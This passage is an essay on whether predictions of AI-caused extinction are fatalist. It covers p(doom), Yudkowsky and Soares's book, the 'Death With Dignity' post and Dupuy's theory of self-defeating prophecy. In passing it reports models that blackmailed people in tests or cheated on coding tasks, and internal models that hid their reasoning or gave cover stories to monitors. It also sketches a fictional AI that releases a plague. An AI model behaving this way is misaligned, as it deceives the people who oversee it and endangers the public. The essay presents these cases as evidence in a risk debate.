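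PauseAI's *List of p(doom) values*, compiled by a group that campaigns for a halt to AI development, collects such figures and includes a warning that people often don't specify the period theirs covers. Among the experts, the list has an entry for ten trigger pulls at Russian roulette. With one bullet in six chambers and a fresh spin each time, ten pulls would kill a player about 84% of the time. The comparison conveys how large some of the experts' numbers are, and it also shows that they leave out a condition. The 84% figure holds only if the player keeps pulling the trigger, so nobody would quote it without that condition to a person who could still put the gun down.

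The public seems to read predictions of doom as conditional even when the condition is left unstated. Axios reported that p(doom) had become a question for lawmakers, investors and ordinary people in September 2026, and that they were asking why anyone is "racing toward a technology its own builders believe could destroy us". That question makes sense only if the builders could stop.

Yudkowsky also dislikes p(doom). *Yudkowsky on "Don't use p(doom)"* reproduces a thread in which he complained that the number had become something like an astrological sign, and that people with the same figure may have completely different ideas of how the world works. He wrote that anyone should want "action-conditional doom", the chance of catastrophe given that people do some particular thing. He proposed asking people for the minimum policy that they think would prevent extinction. A fatalist would answer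 that no policy would, so this question is a better test for fatalism than any p(doom). His remark to Roose seems inconsistent with this view, because he gave a number without a condition.

Commenters complained that Yudkowsky's question doesn't specify who would adopt the policy, since a treaty among great powers is very different from a rule that one country's regulators could impose. They also pointed out that most policies would only make extinction less likely, not prevent it. The person who posted the thread suggested giving two probabilities of doom, one if somebody builds superintelligence soon under present conditions with present techniques, and one all things considered. A commenter objected that techniques will have changed by the time anyone can build superintelligence, so the first figure could greatly overstate the real danger.

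This objection applies equally to Yudkowsky and Soares's book. Their conditional could be true and still have little bearing on the superintelligence that somebody eventually builds. They guard against this with "anything remotely like", which extends the claim to future methods that resemble today's. But they don't say how close the resemblance has to be, so if somebody built a superintelligence and everyone survived, a defender of the book could reply that the builders hadn't really used present methods.

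### Is the conditional itself too certain?

A claim can be conditional and still be far too confident. Amodei accepts that AI could go badly wrong, but he denies that misalignment is "inevitable, or even probable, from first principles". He means that nobody can establish either claim by reasoning about incentives alone, without studying how real systems behave. He thinks that people who don't build AI every day greatly underestimate how often a tidy story turns out to be false. Developers train models in millions of different situations, and are still repeatedly surprised by what the models do in new ones.

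Amodei still thinks AI could be dangerous. A model might pick up rebellion from science fiction, decide that humanity deserves to die because people eat animals, or develop an unstable personality. Any of these could be catastrophic in a powerful enough system, even if the model never reasons that it should seize power. He is not confident that any one of them will happen, and he thinks that people who act decisively and carefully have good odds of avoiding disaster.

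Yudkowsky and Soares agree that nobody can predict what an AI will end up wanting, but they draw the opposite conclusion. They distinguish "hard calls" about the future from "easy calls". It is easy to predict that the chess program Stockfish will beat a human player, even though nobody can predict which moves it will make. Likewise, they think very few of the goals a superintelligence could have leave room for human beings, so they feel able to predict that it will have one that doesn't, without knowing which. Someone can similarly be confident that a particular lottery ticket will lose without knowing how the lottery machine works.

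The disagreement is about whether training produces goals more or less at random. If it does, not knowing what those goals will be supports a confident prediction of disaster. Amodei thinks the goals aren't random, because models pick up humanlike motives from the text they learn from. Barnett and his colleagues, who run the AI company Mechanize, compare training to upbringing. A child who grows up where everyone thinks it immoral to lend money at interest will very probably think so too. If training works like this, disaster is harder to predict than the pessimistic authors claim. They answer that natural selection "trained" humans to reproduce, yet humans invented birth control. But an argument that depends on which analogy is closer can't support anything near certainty.

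Critics also challenge the authors' certainty by breaking the argument into steps. For everyone to die, people have to build superintelligence, fail to align it, ignore early signs of trouble and then lose the conflict, and any of these might not happen. If an argument has five steps and each is 90% likely given the ones before it, the conclusion is only about 59% likely. Yudkowsky calls this the "multiple stage fallacy", because people who split a prediction into stages tend to give every stage a modest-sounding probability and forget that the same result can come about in other ways. The critics' calculation also mixes the conditional claim with the forecast, because one of the five steps is that someone builds superintelligence. Without that step, the figure rises to about 66%, which is still far below what the authors believe.

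Barnett and colleagues make the more radical complaint that nobody could ever show Yudkowsky and Soares to be wrong. They would accept a theory that makes predictions about weaker systems, which people can check in time, instead of a murderous superintelligence as proof, but they find no such theory. They point out that millions of people use AI every day and rarely if ever catch it plotting to kill everyone. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that this is weak evidence, because companies trained the models until they acted friendly, and many different goals would produce the same friendly behaviour. Barnett and colleagues answer that one could say this of anybody. A colleague who brings homemade cookies to the office might be planning to poison everyone, but nobody should think so without some sign of it.

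Yudkowsky and Soares do cite some evidence from existing systems. Material that accompanies the book lists models that blackmailed people in tests or regularly cheated on programming tasks, as well as the chatbot Grok calling itself "MechaHitler". They regard these as signs of "alien drives", but to Barnett and colleagues they look like ordinary human vices. Yudkowsky and Soares are entitled to give bad behaviour more weight than good, just as an employer learns more from a new cashier who steals in the first week than from one who doesn't. But the long record of models that behave well should count for something too.

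The complaint is easiest to see in the book's central story. Kraus finds it unrealistic that the makers of Sable, the fictional AI that destroys humanity, do no real safety testing, and that nobody suspects an AI when Sable starts a plague. But if real events went quite differently, that wouldn't refute the authors, who offered the story as an illustration and count such details among the hard calls. It is difficult to think of any event, short of a harmless superintelligence, that would refute them.

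Yudkowsky replies that the end of a process is often easier to predict than the steps on the way. Defenders point out that climate scientists can say a good deal about the year 2100, although nobody can forecast the weather two months ahead. This is a fair answer to the objection that a long-range prediction requires short-range ones. However, climate scientists rely on physics that they have tested in other ways, and the chess program Stockfish has beaten people in countless games. Nobody has a comparable record for contests between humanity and superintelligence. The reply shows that such confidence is possible in principle, but the authors still have to justify theirs.

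None of this would make their view fatalist. Their claim is still conditional, even though the only way to test it directly is to build a superintelligence. The warning would also be justified with less certainty. Suppose somebody is 90% likely to build superintelligence and a treaty would halve that chance. If superintelligence would kill everyone with 98% probability, the treaty lowers the risk of doom by about 44 percentage points. If that probability is only 50%, the treaty still lowers the risk by more than 22 points.

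The certainty matters much more to the choice of remedy. Someone who starts from 50% and thinks alignment research could lower this to 20% expects the research to cut the overall risk by 27 points, more than the treaty would. Yudkowsky and Soares expect very little from such research. According to Kraus, they claim that people can't tell the right proposed solutions from the wrong ones. If research could lower their 98% only to 96%, it would cut the overall risk by less than two points, and stopping would be the only remedy worth much.

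## Is public despair the same as giving up?

Despair can be a feeling (such as dread or grief), a forecast that things will almost certainly end badly, or a policy of doing nothing. Critics who say that AI pessimists have given up are accusing them of the policy, but they often cite evidence of the feeling or the forecast. Their best evidence of this kind is Yudkowsky's April 2022 post, "MIRI announces new 'Death With Dignity' strategy".

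### Yudkowsky's April Fool's post

Yudkowsky wrote that humanity plainly wasn't going to solve the alignment problem, "or even try very hard". He considered that "survival is unattainable", so he suggested people help humanity die with slightly more dignity. He imagined a researcher at an AI company who finds signs that a system may be planning to deceive its makers. The managers ask what they can do and learn that nobody knows how to build a system that wouldn't do this. They carry on, partly because rival companies are close behind.

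He also thought that persuading the managers would hardly help. If DeepMind and Anthropic both held back, he wrote, Facebook's researchers would destroy the world perhaps a year later. This is closer to fatalism than the argument of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, because the outcome is the same whether or not the most careful companies listen. But it leaves open what would happen if governments stopped every company at once. MIRI later decided that policy and communications would probably take priority over its research.

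Near the end of the post, an imaginary reader asks whether it is all an April Fool's joke. Yudkowsky answers "Why, of course!" and calls it a preview of what he might need to say if things became that desperate. He then tells the reader to decide what to believe by working out what is true. Many readers couldn't tell how much of the post he meant. Jeffrey Ladish, another writer on AI risk, says in *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs* (2022) that he had heard Yudkowsky say nearly all of it outside April Fool's Day.

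In much of the post, Yudkowsky advises people to keep working, tell the truth about the odds, and refuse violent or dishonest schemes, which he thinks would fail anyway. When his imaginary reader asks whether dignity means accepting death and not fighting a hopeless battle, he replies "Don't be ridiculous". He does admit that he worked hardest when he thought humanity's chances were around 50%, partly burned himself out, and is now "trying a little less hard". A critic can fairly call this giving up to some degree, but Yudkowsky is describing his own effort, not recommending that others do the same.

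### Measuring dignity in log odds

Yudkowsky defined dignity as a quantity, humanity's log odds of survival. The odds are the chance of surviving divided by the chance of not surviving, so a 50% chance means odds of 1, and a 66.7% chance means odds of 2. If p is the probability of survival, the log odds in bits are:

log₂(p / (1 − p))

Each doubling of the odds of survival adds one bit of dignity. Raising the chance from 0.1% to 0.2% therefore adds about one bit, and so does raising it from 50% to 66.7%, although the first is a gain of 0.1 percentage points and the second a gain of 16.7.

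Even small gains can build on each other. Ten doublings of the odds would raise humanity's chance of survival from 0.1% to about 51%. The tenth would add almost 17 percentage points, but only because of the nine before it. Yudkowsky accepted that enough people contributing enough bits, or doublings, could save everyone. He told readers not to get their hopes up, because he expected only a handful of projects to contribute a few bits each.

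Yudkowsky's measure of dignity is mainly a remedy for paralysis. According to *MIRI’s “Death with Dignity” in 60 seconds*, people who think that nothing they do has a decent chance of working often do nothing, instead of whatever has the best chance. They could try to change their psychology, but that is hard. They could persuade themselves that some plan will probably succeed, but a false belief about one thing tends to spoil a person's judgment about others. Yudkowsky proposes that they instead aim to raise the log odds of survival, which they can do even if everyone dies. A fatalist couldn't adopt this goal, because fatalism implies that nothing anyone does can change those odds.

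Some readers objected that people should care about the probability of survival itself, and that using log odds can lead them to choose the worse of two plans. Suppose one plan gives humanity a 0.5% chance of survival, and a second is equally likely to give a 0.1% or a 1% chance. The second plan is better because its overall chance is 0.55%. But its average log odds are lower, at about −8.3 bits against −7.6, so someone trying to maximize dignity would reject it.

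Measuring progress in log odds can also draw effort away from the situations where it would do the most good. A hypothetical pessimist might be 90% sure that humanity's chance of survival is 0.1%, but see a 10% possibility that it is 50%. This person can choose between a project that doubles the odds of survival only if the grim estimate is right and one that doubles them only if the hopeful estimate is right. The first project is nine times better in expected bits of log odds, but the second is about eighteen times better for survival, because it raises the chance of survival by an average of 1.67 percentage points, compared with 0.09 for the first.

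Yudkowsky distrusts plans that work only if things are better than they look. He thinks people who make one convenient assumption soon make another. Someone who makes three independent assumptions, each 10% likely, is planning for a world with a probability of 0.1%. In the comments, a defender of log odds suggested a compromise in which people care about probability in the long run but use log odds to choose their next step while the chances are still tiny. Similarly, a gambler who expects to place many more bets stakes only part of his money each time.

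This is a reasonable rule of thumb, but ordinary expected value doesn't justify giving up either. Raising the chance of survival by 0.1 percentage points would save eight million lives in expectation, which is ample reason to work for it whether or not we use log odds.

### What the pessimism amounted to

Rob Bensinger, a colleague of Yudkowsky's at MIRI, tried to clear up the confusion in a comment that Yudkowsky and Soares endorsed. He wrote that the pessimism was sincere, and that the only jokes were the title and the answer about April Fool's Day. He responded "False, obviously" to the idea that MIRI had given up on reducing the risk. He wrote elsewhere that the post's 0% chance wasn't literal, and that he would be shocked if Yudkowsky put humanity's chances as low as one in a billion.

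Bensinger also denied that everyone on MIRI's research team thought success was extremely unlikely. He cited a survey from the year before, in which five MIRI researchers answered 66%, 70%, 70%, 96% and 98%. The question, given in *“Existential risk from AI” survey results* (Bensinger, 2021), was how likely it is that the value of the future will be "drastically less than it could have been" because AI systems don't do what the people deploying them intended. The answers are therefore not probabilities of extinction, since someone could answer 70% and still expect many people to survive in a much worse future than they could have had. Only five of the 17 people he asked at MIRI replied, and he warned that the sample might be skewed in either direction. The median answer of all 44 respondents, who came from several organisations, was 30%.

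Another question in the survey is more useful for detecting fatalism. Bensinger asked how likely such a loss was because humanity did not do enough technical AI safety research. He told respondents to compare the future they expected with one in which civilization had made a huge effort, such as ten thousand top researchers working for 200 years before anyone built advanced AI. A fatalist would answer close to zero. One respondent who gave 96% for the risk from misbehaving AI gave 98% here, and so expected a disaster that enough research would almost certainly have averted. Another gave 90% for that risk and 20% here, explaining that technical research was necessary but that people would also need to do much else. Neither answer is fatalist, but a person could believe that an effort this large would succeed and that every realistic one would fail.

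Soares has changed his estimates in response to events. According to Bensinger, Soares thought in 2014 that people had only a 5% chance of building adequate safeguards into advanced AI. He became more hopeful after a conference in Puerto Rico, where the cooperation impressed him, and for a time put humanity's chance of success at 10% or more. He lowered his estimate again when the political situation got worse and he concluded that some important people understood the problem less well than he had thought. A fatalist would have had no reason to revise his estimate because of how other people behaved.

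### Crushed readers and new recruits

One reader swore at the post and called it "tantamount to giving up" on an emotional level. Another said it had brought them to tears and asked how to live with the idea that humanity was doomed. A newcomer asked why everyone on the site agreed that AI would inevitably destroy the planet, and was told that they didn't. But one reader wrote that the post had finally convinced them to try to solve alignment, because they now saw they couldn't leave it to the experts. *Mental Health and the Alignment Problem*, a collection of advice, records that many people went on to publish their own ways of coping.

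These comments show that both reactions occurred, but not which was more common, because people who quietly lost heart had little reason to comment. Ladish did mention a leading alignment researcher who told him that Yudkowsky's constant talk of failing plans had hurt their motivation. Finding out how such messages affect people in general would take experiments.

Ladish accepted Yudkowsky's strategy for the sake of argument and objected to its name. "Dying with dignity" made him think of a terminally ill patient who has stopped fighting. He preferred "playing to your outs", a phrase from the card game Magic: The Gathering. An out is a card that could still win a game the player is losing. A player who is far behind should work out which draws would make a win possible and plan for one of them, however unlikely, because trying to limit the damage usually means losing more slowly.

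Several people replied that card players can often work out their outs, but nobody knows all of humanity's. They warned that someone who wrongly believes only a reckless scheme can buy time might ruin better plans they haven't heard of. One of the outs might be that the situation is less dire than it looks, and a desperate gamble could throw that away. Ladish conceded that this was a legitimate concern, but thought the shortage of people looking for good plans was a bigger problem than dangerous plans. A defender of Yudkowsky's phrase argued that when two plans seem hopeless, people may still sense which is more dignified. Both camps wanted people to keep working, but they disagreed about which words would help them think clearly and work hard.

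### Retirement savings and other life plans

Journalists have since looked for despair in how pessimists live. In *The AI Doomers Are Getting Doomier*, published in The Atlantic in August 2025, Wong (2025) wrote that they were drifting towards "a sort of fatalism". Soares told Wong that time had run out, and that he was now much more focused on "awareness raising" than on research. But raising awareness makes sense only if people who become aware can do something, so Soares seems to have lost hope in research rather than in action generally. That December, a journalist's note on his report for MIT Technology Review, *The Doomers Feel Undeterred*, described a movement on the defensive for a different reason. Talk of an AI bubble and a disappointing new model from OpenAI had made its warnings look less urgent.

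Soares said in an October 2026 interview that he hadn't paid into his 401(k), an American retirement account, for a decade. *A former Google engineer is so sure AI will destroy humanity* (Esposito, 2026) reported that Soares puts the odds of AI ending humanity at over 50%. Wilkins's (2026) headline for *Top AI Safety Researcher Says He's Stopped Saving for Retirement* described him as "so sure we're all going to die". Yet Soares also told the interviewer "I don't think it's inevitable", and said that people could still stop the race to build the most dangerous kind of AI (TechSpot, *AI safety expert stops saving for retirement*, 2026).

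A decision not to save is evidence that someone doesn't expect to live to spend the money, but it doesn't show whether they think the danger could be averted. Soares has worked on AI alignment for 12 years, including the whole decade in which he paid nothing into the account. Even as evidence of a gloomy forecast, the decision is unclear, since someone who expected AI to make everybody rich would also have little reason to save.

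Other people have also worked hard despite grim expectations. The Chinese blogger 不懂经 (2026), in *他们不交社保了，还准备把储蓄都花光*, republished a report by Rob Price of Business Insider on people in Silicon Valley who were spending their savings or building shelters. One of them, an AI researcher whom Price called Henry, saw about a 50% chance that AI would threaten everyone's survival within a few years. He worked at a small safety laboratory, had sworn off dating to concentrate on the job, and gave a third of his income to AI safety charities. In case this work failed, he was also spending his free time planning a shelter against engineered diseases, made from a pressurized tent, air filters and three years' worth of food, for less than $10,000.

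Many pessimists keep saving for retirement. In a discussion called *How have shorter AI timelines been affecting you*, one person was still saving, but was also spending more freely, donating only to work on existential risk, and moving into an AI career. When Annapurna (2026) asked an online forum in November, *Has anyone here stopped saving for retirement?*, one person replied that somebody with an 80% chance of dying within two years still needs a plan for the other 20%. *You can't really bet on doom* proposes a better test of sincerity, which is whether people who think survival depends on stopping AI, and that stopping it might work, are putting a lot of their time and money into stopping it.

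Feelings are an even poorer guide to what people will do. In *A Slow Guide to Confronting Doom*, a parent who doesn't know whether an infant daughter will reach adolescence treats what to believe, what to do and what to feel as separate questions. Yudkowsky's feelings are harder to interpret. Journalists often ask him how he copes with the end of the world. In *Eliezer’s Unteachable Methods of Sanity* (December 2025), he explains that he greatly dislikes drama, remembers that the story isn't about him, and has simply decided to stay sane. A commenter pointed out that someone could be this calm either while still working for a good outcome or after giving up, and asked him which it was.

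People can also expect disaster without feeling or doing much about it. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) cites an October 2025 YouGov survey in which 53% of 1,770 American adults thought it somewhat or very likely that AI would destroy humanity. Most of them presumably went on with their lives as before. If the critics are worried about inaction, they have more reason to worry about this group than about Soares or Henry.

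### Fear inside the AI companies

By late 2026, despair about controlling AI had spread among the people who build it. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) reported for Axios that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies' strongest internal models could be released safely. Mills spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates, who said the models had proved difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control in internal tests. They also said the most advanced models sometimes hid their reasoning or gave a cover story to satisfy the people monitoring them.

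Some of these sources thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models entirely. Some employees were discussing whether to keep future models for internal use only, although Anthropic told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". One researcher predicted that AI systems will successfully trick people "if we continue trying to make models much smarter". This is a conditional warning, and people who call for a stop to training are proposing a way to keep the condition from being met.

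The employees' deeper worry was about their employers. Several feared that executives would choose profit over safety, or had lost touch with how serious the risks were. The companies disputed this. OpenAI said it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases, and Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back even if that hurt the company. An employee who distrusts these assurances can argue for a halt, resign in protest as Jacob Coxon did, or carry on. Someone who believed that training should stop, but continued because another company would do it anyway, would be closer to fatalism than Soares is, even if they felt cheerful and saved money.

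## How can a prophecy of doom be meant to prove false?

People sometimes announce a disaster as certain because they hope to prevent it. If listeners believe them and act, the disaster doesn't come and the announcement proves false. This is called a self-defeating prophecy. A famous early example is in the Bible. Several philosophers who wrote after Hiroshima thought humanity needed prophets of this kind. One of them, Jean-Pierre Dupuy, has tried to work out how people could believe such a prophecy and still prevent the disaster.

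### Jonah and Noah

God orders Jonah to preach against the wicked city of Nineveh. Jonah runs away but finally obeys, and announces that Nineveh will fall in forty days. He mentions no condition, but the people fast and repent, and God spares them. According to *Diabolical Diagramming* (Shores, 2022), Dupuy thinks Jonah ran away because he foresaw that if the Ninevites listened to him, their city would survive and he would be a false prophet.

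In the biblical story, Jonah's prophecy is worded as if Nineveh's fall were inevitable, and he never tells anyone that repentance could prevent it. The Ninevites still act as if the prophecy were conditional, and their king hopes that God may relent. He could have reasoned, as in the lazy argument, that a doomed city has nothing to gain by fasting. The story implies that Nineveh was spared because its people repented, and that it would have fallen if the king had reasoned that way.

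In *Enlightened Doomsaying and the Concern for the Future*, Dupuy quotes a story about Noah by Günther Anders, a German Jewish philosopher who wrote about the atomic bomb. Anders's Noah is tired of forecasting a flood that nobody takes seriously, so he puts on sackcloth and ashes, which only a man mourning a child or a wife may do. A crowd gathers and asks who has died. Noah answers that many have, and that his listeners are the dead. When they ask when this happened, he says "Tomorrow". He has come to mourn them today because nobody will be left to do it after the flood. He then goes home, and that evening a carpenter comes and offers to help him build an ark so that the prophecy "may become false". A roofer joins them because it is already raining over the mountains.

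Noah has predicted that a flood will come and that everyone will drown. The carpenter can falsify only the second prediction, because an ark doesn't stop the rain. Noah may be a fatalist about the flood, as an astronomer is about an eclipse, without being one about the deaths. He also can't believe everything he told the crowd, because if he were sure everyone would drown, he would have no use for an ark.

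Anders thought people had lived in Noah's situation since 1945. In *Apocalypse without Kingdom*, published in English long after his death, Anders (2019) compares people in the nuclear age with the early Christians, who expected the world to end soon and had to explain why it hadn't. He thought the Christians' expectation was unfounded, whereas nuclear weapons really could end the world, and no kingdom of God would follow. But both groups had to stop people from mistaking "not yet" for "never". Anders thought people could only keep postponing the end, because they can't lose the ability to destroy themselves and so can't remove the danger for good.

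### Jonas on bad forecasts

Hans Jonas, a friend of Anders from their student days in Marburg, defended prophets like Noah in *The Imperative of Responsibility*, which he published in German in 1979. "The prophecy of doom is made to avert its coming", he wrote, and it would be very unjust to laugh at the alarmists afterwards because things had not turned out so badly. Claremont Review of Books' *Technology Philosophy and Faith*, a review of the book, describes the purpose of such predictions as practical, not theoretical. Jonas thought the alarmists' mistake might be to their credit, whereas the biblical Jonah dreaded being wrong. Jonas and Jonah have the same name in French, and Dupuy plays on this in a chapter title, "Jonah vs. Jonas", which Childs mentions in *Making Catastrophe 'Possible'*, a review of Dupuy's main book on the subject.

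Jonas also proposed a rule that people should listen to prophecies of doom more than to prophecies of salvation. The effects of modern technology reach much further than anyone can foresee, so forecasts about it are always uncertain. Jonas took this uncertainty as a reason for caution rather than a reason to ignore the forecasts. In a passage that the University of Vienna (2018) reprints in a selection of his texts, he argues that ethics has to take the uncertainty into account, and he derives the rule from this.

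The rule depends on the moral principle that nobody may ever make the existence or the essence of humanity "a stake in the hazards of action" (quoted in Dinneen, 2014, *Hans Jonas's Noble 'Heuristics of Fear'*). Suppose a new technology has a 99% chance of making everyone rich and a 1% chance of killing everyone. Someone who weighs risks against benefits might accept the gamble if the riches were great enough, but Jonas would refuse it however great they were.

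Jonas thought fear could also teach people what they value. Franzini Tibaldeo (2015), in *The Heuristics of Fear*, explains that for Jonas revulsion comes before knowledge. We recoil from an imagined future, as many readers do from Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World*, and so discover what we want to protect. But people don't naturally fear for those who will live centuries from now the way they fear for their own lives. Jonas therefore thought we have a duty to imagine the misfortunes of future generations and let ourselves be moved by them. He admitted that his emphasis on fear was one-sided, and cited Aristotle's advice to lean away from the fault we are more prone to.

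Jonas's rule is about which forecast to act on, not which is more likely to be true, so a person can follow it and still think the good forecast is more probable. The rule gives little help when each choice could end in catastrophe, as when a technology might destroy humanity but giving it up might leave people defenceless against a plague.

A further worry is honesty. Jonas wondered whether politicians might one day have to resort to mass deception, which he called Plato's "noble lie", or even to a well-meaning tyranny, to make people consume less. Some critics accuse him of authoritarianism. Dinneen replies that these passages are themselves warnings, meant to make people restrain themselves before a tyranny is needed. This reading is charitable, but Jonas did also hope that people could bear to hear the truth, writing that "perhaps the grim truth can also inspire".

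### Dupuy's loop in time

In a paper he gave at Stanford in 2005, Dupuy argues that the main obstacle to preventing catastrophes is that people who know about a coming catastrophe still don't believe in it, and that more research won't change this. Experts had told one government after another about global warming, with little result. He cites an English researcher's observation that communities tend to recognise a risk only to the extent that they think solutions exist. He also quotes the philosopher Henri Bergson, who remembered that before August 1914 a war with Germany had seemed to him both probable and impossible. When war came, Bergson was struck by how easily it became real.

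If Dupuy is right, people come to believe that a catastrophe is possible only once it has happened. If somebody prevents it, people go on thinking it was impossible, and the effort looks like a waste.

Dupuy thinks the problem lies in how people picture time. Most of us imagine the future as a tree that forks wherever somebody could decide differently, which he calls "occurring time". On this picture, a warning tells people what would happen if they took no preventive measures, so he says it isn't strictly a prediction. For example, the French service Bison futé forecasts holiday traffic so that drivers will change their plans. If they do and the roads stay clear, nobody thinks there is a paradox. But Dupuy believes the same picture makes people complacent about catastrophes, because there is always a branch on which everything turns out well, and they trust that they are on it.

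His alternative is "projected time", in which there is only one future and it is as fixed as the past. People act on what they expect, and their actions bring about the future they expected. A forecaster then has to find a mathematical fixed point, which here means a forecast that will still be right after people have heard it and reacted.

Suppose a forecaster announces that x percent of holidaymakers will leave on Saturday. Some of them change their plans to avoid the queues, so that 80 − 0.6x percent actually leave then. If the forecaster announces 80 percent, only 32 percent will leave and the forecast will be wrong, but if the forecaster announces 50 percent, 50 percent will leave and the forecast will be right.

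Dupuy's own example is French economic planning. The planners looked for an image of the future that was attractive enough for people to want it and credible enough for people to act to bring it about. Everyone could then treat the planned future as settled, even though they knew it depended on what they did.

A prophet of doom may not be able to find a fixed point, meaning a prediction that still comes true after people react to it. If he announces a catastrophe, people prevent it, and if he announces that it won't happen, they relax and it does. Dupuy concludes that the catastrophe itself can't be the fixed point. If the prospect of it deterred people perfectly, it would never happen. In projected time, an event that never happens was never possible, so people would have had nothing to fear.

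Dupuy's solution is to add the words "barring an accident". People should agree on a future in which they escape the catastrophe, except for a very small probability, ε, that they fail. He claims that this small chance of failure is why deterrence works with probability 1 − ε. If ε were zero, the catastrophe would disappear from the future and nobody would fear it. By 2020 he had stopped treating this as a matter of probability. In *Les paradoxes de la prophétie de malheur*, he argues that probabilities apply to alternatives and that a fixed future has none. Instead, he holds that the catastrophe and the escape from it are somehow both present, and that the catastrophe's share should be as small as possible.

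Dupuy illustrates the idea with near misses. His daughter once flew from Rio de Janeiro to Paris the day before an aircraft on the same route disappeared into the sea. He was still shaken years later, but doubts he would have been if she had flown a month earlier, although she would have been just as safe. He also cites the Cold War, when the superpowers came close to nuclear war dozens of times. Robert McNamara, the former US defence secretary, concluded that "we lucked out". Dupuy suggests that these narrow escapes may also have protected people by keeping them afraid.

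### The quarrel with the collapse theorists

Dupuy calls it absurd to say that people have the best chance of avoiding a catastrophe if they regard it as certain. He complains that *collapsologues*, French writers who expect industrial civilization to collapse, have wrongly attributed this idea to him. Many readers nonetheless think he recommends simply believing in doom. The theologian Michael Rosenberger, for example, describes the core of Dupuy's theory as the demand that people treat an environmental catastrophe as certain to happen, and quotes the slogan that to believe in fate is to prevent it from coming true.

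Dupuy thinks that the cause of the writers who predict collapse is just and that a collapse is possible, but he objects to the way they announce it. Yves Cochet, a former environment minister, wrote in 2019 that the collapse of globalized society was certain by about 2030, give or take a few years, and that people could now change its course only marginally. This is very close to fatalism, since it leaves people almost nothing to do. Dupuy accuses such writers of forgetting that they influence public opinion. Because they don't think about how people will react, they may only add to the panic.

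Dupuy considers complacent optimists equally dangerous. He quotes the philosopher Karl Jaspers, who wrote that people who are certain of war help to bring it about, while those who are certain of peace become careless and drift into war. Both groups make a catastrophe more likely by giving others a reason not to act, but only the pessimists help their own prediction come true. Dupuy wants prophets to announce that humanity will escape, with the disaster faintly visible in the background, like a watermark. Anders's Noah, by contrast, told his neighbours that they were already dead.

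### Can a future be both fixed and averted?

The obvious objection to Dupuy is that if people prevent a catastrophe, it was never part of a fixed future. *Diabolical Diagramming* reconstructs his answer. In projected time, the statement "by 2100 a catastrophe will necessarily have happened" can be true today and become false in 2100 if none has occurred, because the truth of statements about what is possible or necessary depends on when people make them.

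This makes the theory consistent, but it conflicts with ordinary speech, in which a person who predicted a catastrophe by 2100 was wrong all along if none has happened by then. Shores also asks whether a series of failed predictions wouldn't amount to a record of branching time, with the predicted path as one branch and the actual path as the other. And if people really believed in a fixed future, they could just as well choose one without a catastrophe.

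Dupuy holds that people's actions cause the future in projected time, so he is not a fatalist by the test of what action would cause. Projected time still resembles fatalism in that the future would be the same even if people acted differently now, much as Oedipus would have killed his father whatever anyone did. But when a group agrees to treat its future as fixed, Dupuy says, everybody knows that it depends on them and accepts its fixity as a convention. He asks people to reason as if the future were fixed because he thinks this will make them act. According to Shores, he requires a theory of time to be consistent and useful, but not true.

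Dupuy may not need such a theory. A forecaster who works with ordinary probabilities can also take people's reactions into account. Suppose that announcing a risk p frightens people into precautions that leave the actual risk at 0.6 − 0.5p. A forecast of 40% will then be accurate, and it requires only branching time. Dupuy could reply that people would know a figure like 40% but not believe it. That is a psychological claim, though, and it needs evidence about how people respond. Childs believes that Dupuy's model could break the paralysis over climate change, but gives no example of it doing so.

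Other critics doubt that the theory would motivate anyone. Shores reports Benoît Pelopidas's objections that people who see how hard the theory would be to put into practice might just hope for good luck, and that people who have never lived through a severe catastrophe might not fear one enough to act. Shores adds that Dupuy's theory depends on people coordinating around a shared image of the future, although some of them profit from the present course. He recalls a story by the writer Douglas Rushkoff about five wealthy men who wanted advice on the future of technology and spent an hour discussing how to control their guards after society had collapsed.

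Shores prefers a branching future, an idea he bases on the work of the French philosopher Gilles Deleuze. Deleuze wrote about the painter Francis Bacon, who would throw paint at part of a half-finished picture and let the accident change the rest. In this way, a bird landing in a field became a carcass, an umbrella and a bloodied skull. Deleuze also wrote about sea battles, in which each side fights for a different future and chance helps to decide between them. Shores concludes that a small disruption in the right place can spread and weaken powerful interests' control over what happens next. He argues that if catastrophe is almost certain, making the outcome less certain can only help, though he concedes that leaving the planet to chance sounds reckless.

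That last step works only if things are already desperate. Adding uncertainty is an improvement if it lowers the risk from 95% to nearer 50%, but a disaster in itself if it raises the risk from 10% towards 50%. Dupuy and Shores also have different audiences in mind. Complacent people may need to hear that the danger is real, whereas people who think powerful opponents have already won need to hear that the outcome is still open.

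### Judging a warning when nothing happens

Dupuy observes that prophets of doom get no credit whether or not the disaster comes. If it does, some people may even blame them for it. If it doesn't, people make fun of them, and it seems to occur to nobody that the warning may have worked.

But a disaster that never comes doesn't vindicate the prophet either. People may have heeded the warning or changed course for some other reason, or there may never have been any danger. Jonas wrote only that being wrong *may* be to the alarmists' credit. How much we can learn from the outcome depends on what the alarmists said. The table compares a bare prophecy, "Disaster will come", with a conditional warning, "If you do this, disaster will follow".

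| Did people do it? | Did disaster come? | Bare prophecy | Conditional warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | True | Borne out |
| Yes | No | False | Refuted |
| No | No | False | Not refuted |
| No | Yes | True | Not refuted, but the disaster had another cause |

When people avoid the action a conditional warning describes, the warning isn't refuted, but it gains no support either. "If you walk under this ladder, the moon will explode" also remains unrefuted as long as everybody avoids the ladder.

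Suppose one engineer says that a bridge has a 95% chance of collapsing this winter if lorries keep using it, and another puts the chance at 10%. The mayor trusts them equally. If the lorries keep crossing and the bridge stands, the mayor should now think there is only about a 5% chance that the first engineer was right. If the mayor closes the bridge and it stands, the mayor learns nothing about who was right, assuming that neither engineer expected an empty bridge to fall. But somebody can still cut out a cable and test its strength, or look at a bridge of the same design that stayed open. In the same way, people can judge a warning they have heeded by the evidence for the mechanism behind it.

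Warnings of human extinction are harder to judge because nobody would survive to confirm a correct one. Every past announcement that the world was about to end has failed, but survivors would see the same record even if the next warning were correct. The record is more useful as evidence about methods. If earlier prophets relied on dreams or numerology, their failures are a good reason to distrust the next person who does the same, but a much weaker reason to distrust someone who can point to a working bomb.

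Anders was therefore right that "not yet" doesn't mean "never", but a prophet can also use this to avoid ever admitting a mistake. Waiting can't refute a prediction that the end will come if the prediction has no deadline. Jonah gave Nineveh forty days and Cochet gave globalized society until about 2030, so people can check both predictions.

### What each form gains and loses

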